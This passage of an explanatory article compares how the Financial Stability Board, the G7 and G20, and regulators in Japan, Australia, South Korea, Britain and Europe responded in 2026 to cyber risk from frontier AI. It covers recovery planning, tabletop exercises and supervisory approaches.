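The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the financial authorities of 24 countries and jurisdictions. Its chair, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey, wrote to the G20 finance ministers and central bank governors before their meeting in Asheville, North Carolina. The FSB published the letter on August 31.

Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, presented cyber risk from AI as the most immediate concern facing the global financial system. The FSB's press release (2026) makes a narrower claim, that cyber risk is the most immediate concern about frontier AI. Bailey also warned about government debt, private credit and the growing use of borrowed money in stock markets, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026). Neither the press release nor Regulation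 Tomorrow's summary ranks cyberattacks above these.

Bailey asked financial institutions and technology providers to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies". A bank's recovery plan usually relies on other firms' systems still working. It may intend to call in its vendor's engineers, move a service to a second cloud provider or send urgent payments through another bank. If an attack hits all these firms on the same day, each plan may fail even though it would have worked if only one bank had been hit.

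He also wanted firms to be able to restore critical systems and data from "bare metal", which means starting with empty machines and reinstalling everything from copies the attacker could not reach, since an intruder may have tampered with the software that normally handles recovery. Martin compared this with a worst case in Britain's National Risk Register, in which attackers overwrite the hard drives of financial infrastructure. Recovery could take years, and customers who no longer trusted their account balances might withdraw their money.

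None of the working group's nine measures is devoted to rebuilding systems in this way. The eighth, on proactive suspension, mainly concerns banks whose systems still work and can be switched back on. Bailey's letter therefore points to a gap in the Japanese advice, at least for the largest institutions.

The evidence about the danger was mixed. Martin wrote on September 1 that software companies were issuing more patches but that nobody had yet seen widespread exploitation of the newly disclosed flaws. In October, the IMF reported that in more than 70 percent of cases in 2026, software makers had barely managed to close a flaw before attackers used it, up 20 percentage points in a year. That figure comes from *AI-attacker mot banker ökar*, an article by Colliander (2026) for the Swedish news site Realtid. Both findings can be true if the IMF counted only flaws that attackers exploited, since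 attackers may still be using a small share of all flaws but using those sooner.

Bailey also urged governments to make the safe release of AI models a priority. Katayama had doubted in April that anyone could restrict such models. The FSB cannot give orders to governments or developers, so acting on this part of the letter is up to the countries where the developers are based.

### What the G7 and G20 agreed

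The G20 ministers did little with the letter. In their statement of September 1, the G20 (2026) recognized the importance of addressing AI's risks to finance and of using AI to strengthen cyber resilience. They also looked forward to an FSB paper on sound practices for adopting AI. They did not mention simultaneous disruption or recovery from bare metal. China rejected four paragraphs of the statement, but those concern energy trade, economic imbalances and sovereign debt. The world's two leading AI powers therefore both accepted the sentences on AI, perhaps because these require little of any country.

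The G7 finance ministers met separately in Asheville on August 31 and confirmed the importance of the financial risks from AI, according to Jiji Press' *G20 Finance Leaders Kick Off Meeting in U.S* (2026).

Katayama told reporters on October 16 that the ministers, meeting in Bangkok, had approved joint tabletop exercises on frontier AI after their deputies had discussed the idea. A Japanese finance ministry official told Reuters that the exercises would simulate AI-driven attacks and that governments would use the results to revise their crisis manuals. Colliander, who relayed the Reuters report, added that private financial institutions might take part in some scenarios.

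In a tabletop exercise, officials receive an invented crisis in stages and say what they would do at each one. The organizers might announce that a cloud provider has failed at 9 a.m. in Tokyo, when it is 1 a.m. in London. The officials must then decide whom to call in London, whether to keep the Tokyo market open, and what to tell the public before the British authorities have said anything. Such an exercise can expose an outdated telephone list or two authorities that each expect the other to act, but not whether a bank's software would withstand an attack. To test that, the FSA was considering drills at financial institutions that would use advanced AI models, Jiji Press reported in July.

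The French presidency's communiqué from Bangkok does not mention the exercises and says only that the ministers "discussed" the effect of frontier AI on cyber risk and ways to strengthen collective preparedness, according to Radiocor's *G7*. Katayama's account is probably accurate, because the Financial Times had already reported the idea and a second Japanese official described it in detail. The governments had not set a date for the exercises when EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026) appeared on October 17.

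The G7's Cyber Expert Group had already finished a cross-border exercise in May, simulating a large cyberattack on several member countries. The Bank of Japan's *G7サイバー・エキスパート・グループによる2026年クロスボーダー協調演習実施の公表* (2026) announced it in August. The new exercises would add attackers who use frontier AI.

The G7's digital ministers discussed AI security at an online meeting on October 20. The chair's statement mentions a specialist high-level group as an option, according to *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026).

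By early December, the G7 had agreed to share information and best practices among experts and, according to Katayama, to hold exercises. No public document appears to contain the criteria for repairs that she described in July. Neither the G7 nor the G20 had adopted a binding rule on frontier AI for banks.

### How four countries organized their response

The practical work stayed with national regulators, whose approaches differed. Britain is a better comparison than the United States because its authorities published their advice, while the best-known American step, Bessent's April meeting with Wall Street's leaders, was private.

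| | Japan | Australia | South Korea | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who convenes | FSA, with a bank executive as chair | The prudential and securities regulators | Financial Supervisory Service | Treasury, Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority, which issued joint guidance |
| Who attends | 36 outside bodies, including AI developers and IT vendors | More than 600 people from 380 entities | Security chiefs and industry associations | No comparable forum announced |
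| What is public | Members, purpose and nine measures | Open letters and the main themes of nine roundtables | Demands, timetable and focus of inspections | The guidance and a financial stability report |
| What binds | Request without a penalty | Stated expectations, alongside existing obligations | Voluntary correction, then inspections and possible sanctions | Guidance, alongside existing rules |

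Australia's regulators reached the most firms directly. They published open letters about the risks and how they expected firms to respond, then invited firms of all sizes, including mortgage brokers, to the roundtables. According to Broker Daily, some larger firms shared knowledge and resources with smaller ones at the roundtables. In Japan, small lenders have to rely on associations to speak for them and pass on the advice.

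The Australians also published a summary of what participants said, without naming them. Firms wanted clear triggers for escalating an incident and clear responsibility for decisions, and they worried that trouble at a cloud, payments or telecommunications company could spread. Japan's working group has published no such summary. But a bank can more easily admit which of its systems it cannot patch in Japan's smaller, closed group than at a roundtable for hundreds of firms. The smaller group is also better suited to settling practical questions with vendors and AI developers.

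South Korea's supervisor relied more on its authority. On September 9 it summoned security chiefs to a meeting attended by representatives of 16 major financial companies and associations, according to Financial News' *Prepare for AI Hacking Threats* (2026). It told them that the US vulnerability database had published 35,872 new flaws in the first half of 2026, 51.6 percent more than a year earlier. It also blamed several recent incidents on basic failures, such as missing patches and former employees' accounts that still worked.

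The supervisor was considering lighter penalties for firms that corrected such weaknesses by the end of November, and it threatened stern action if a token effort led to a major incident. This gives banks a reason to look for their own faults, which the Japanese request leaves largely to their judgment. The risk is that a bank may concentrate on what inspectors are likely to check.

Within about a month, hackers had exposed the personal data of at least 140,000 people in attacks on Korean banks, including Shinhan Bank and KB Kookmin Bank. The hackers reportedly used advanced AI tools. The attacks are a poor test of the Korean method, because the firms still had weeks left to finish their corrections.

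In guidance issued in May, the British authorities asked firms for effective means to prevent, detect, contain and respond to attacks (Muncaster, 2026, *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*). By October, the Bank of England was working with banks on plans to rebuild their systems. Its deputy governor Sarah Breeden said that banks could no longer assume their defenses would hold against AI-driven attacks. Britain has thus gone further than Japan in preparing for an attack that succeeds, at least in what the authorities have made public.

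Australia and South Korea also encouraged banks to use AI for defense, which the short-term measures do not do. Therese McCarthy Hockey of Australia's prudential regulator said nothing would find and patch vulnerabilities faster than AI. South Korea planned to keep relaxing its network separation rules, which make it hard for banks to use AI tools that run on outside servers.

### Was Japan as fast as the United States?

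According to the Financial Services Agency, Katayama said on June 24 that Japan was moving about as quickly as the United States, while Europe still seemed to be "hesitating in various ways". She acknowledged in the same answer that she did not know what instructions the American authorities had given their banks.

The United States moved first on the steps with known dates. Bessent had warned Wall Street's leaders before Katayama met the megabanks on April 24, and JPMorganChase had access to Mythos from April 7, eight weeks before Anthropic announced access for Japanese institutions. Japan may have been as fast in advising its banks, since the request went out within seven weeks of Anthropic's announcement of Mythos, but the American advice was private, so the two can't be compared. Katayama's claim is fair if it means that Japan followed within weeks.

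Her remark about Europe fits the euro area better than Britain, which published its guidance in the same month as Japan. The European Central Bank wrote to 110 banks on July 7, more than six weeks after the Japanese request. The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system, issued a warning the same day, according to PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System*.

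If Katayama meant the use of AI models, "hesitating" is a less fair description of Europe, because at least part of its delay came from a lack of access. A week before Katayama's remark, at the Evian summit, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had argued that sharing the best models was in the mutual interest of Europe and the United States, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026).

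European supervisors also had a binding EU law on digital resilience. In May, Sweden's financial supervisor reported that many of the 50 banks, insurers and other companies it had reviewed fell short of the law's requirements. Their faults included weak plans for crises and recovery. The review was not specifically about frontier AI, but it showed the supervisor which firms needed to improve.

Japan was slower to arrange checks. The European Central Bank had asked its banks for action plans, and on September 29 the Swedish supervisor said it would visit firms to examine their defenses against advanced AI. The FSA does not appear to have announced a similar review of how banks carried out the May request.
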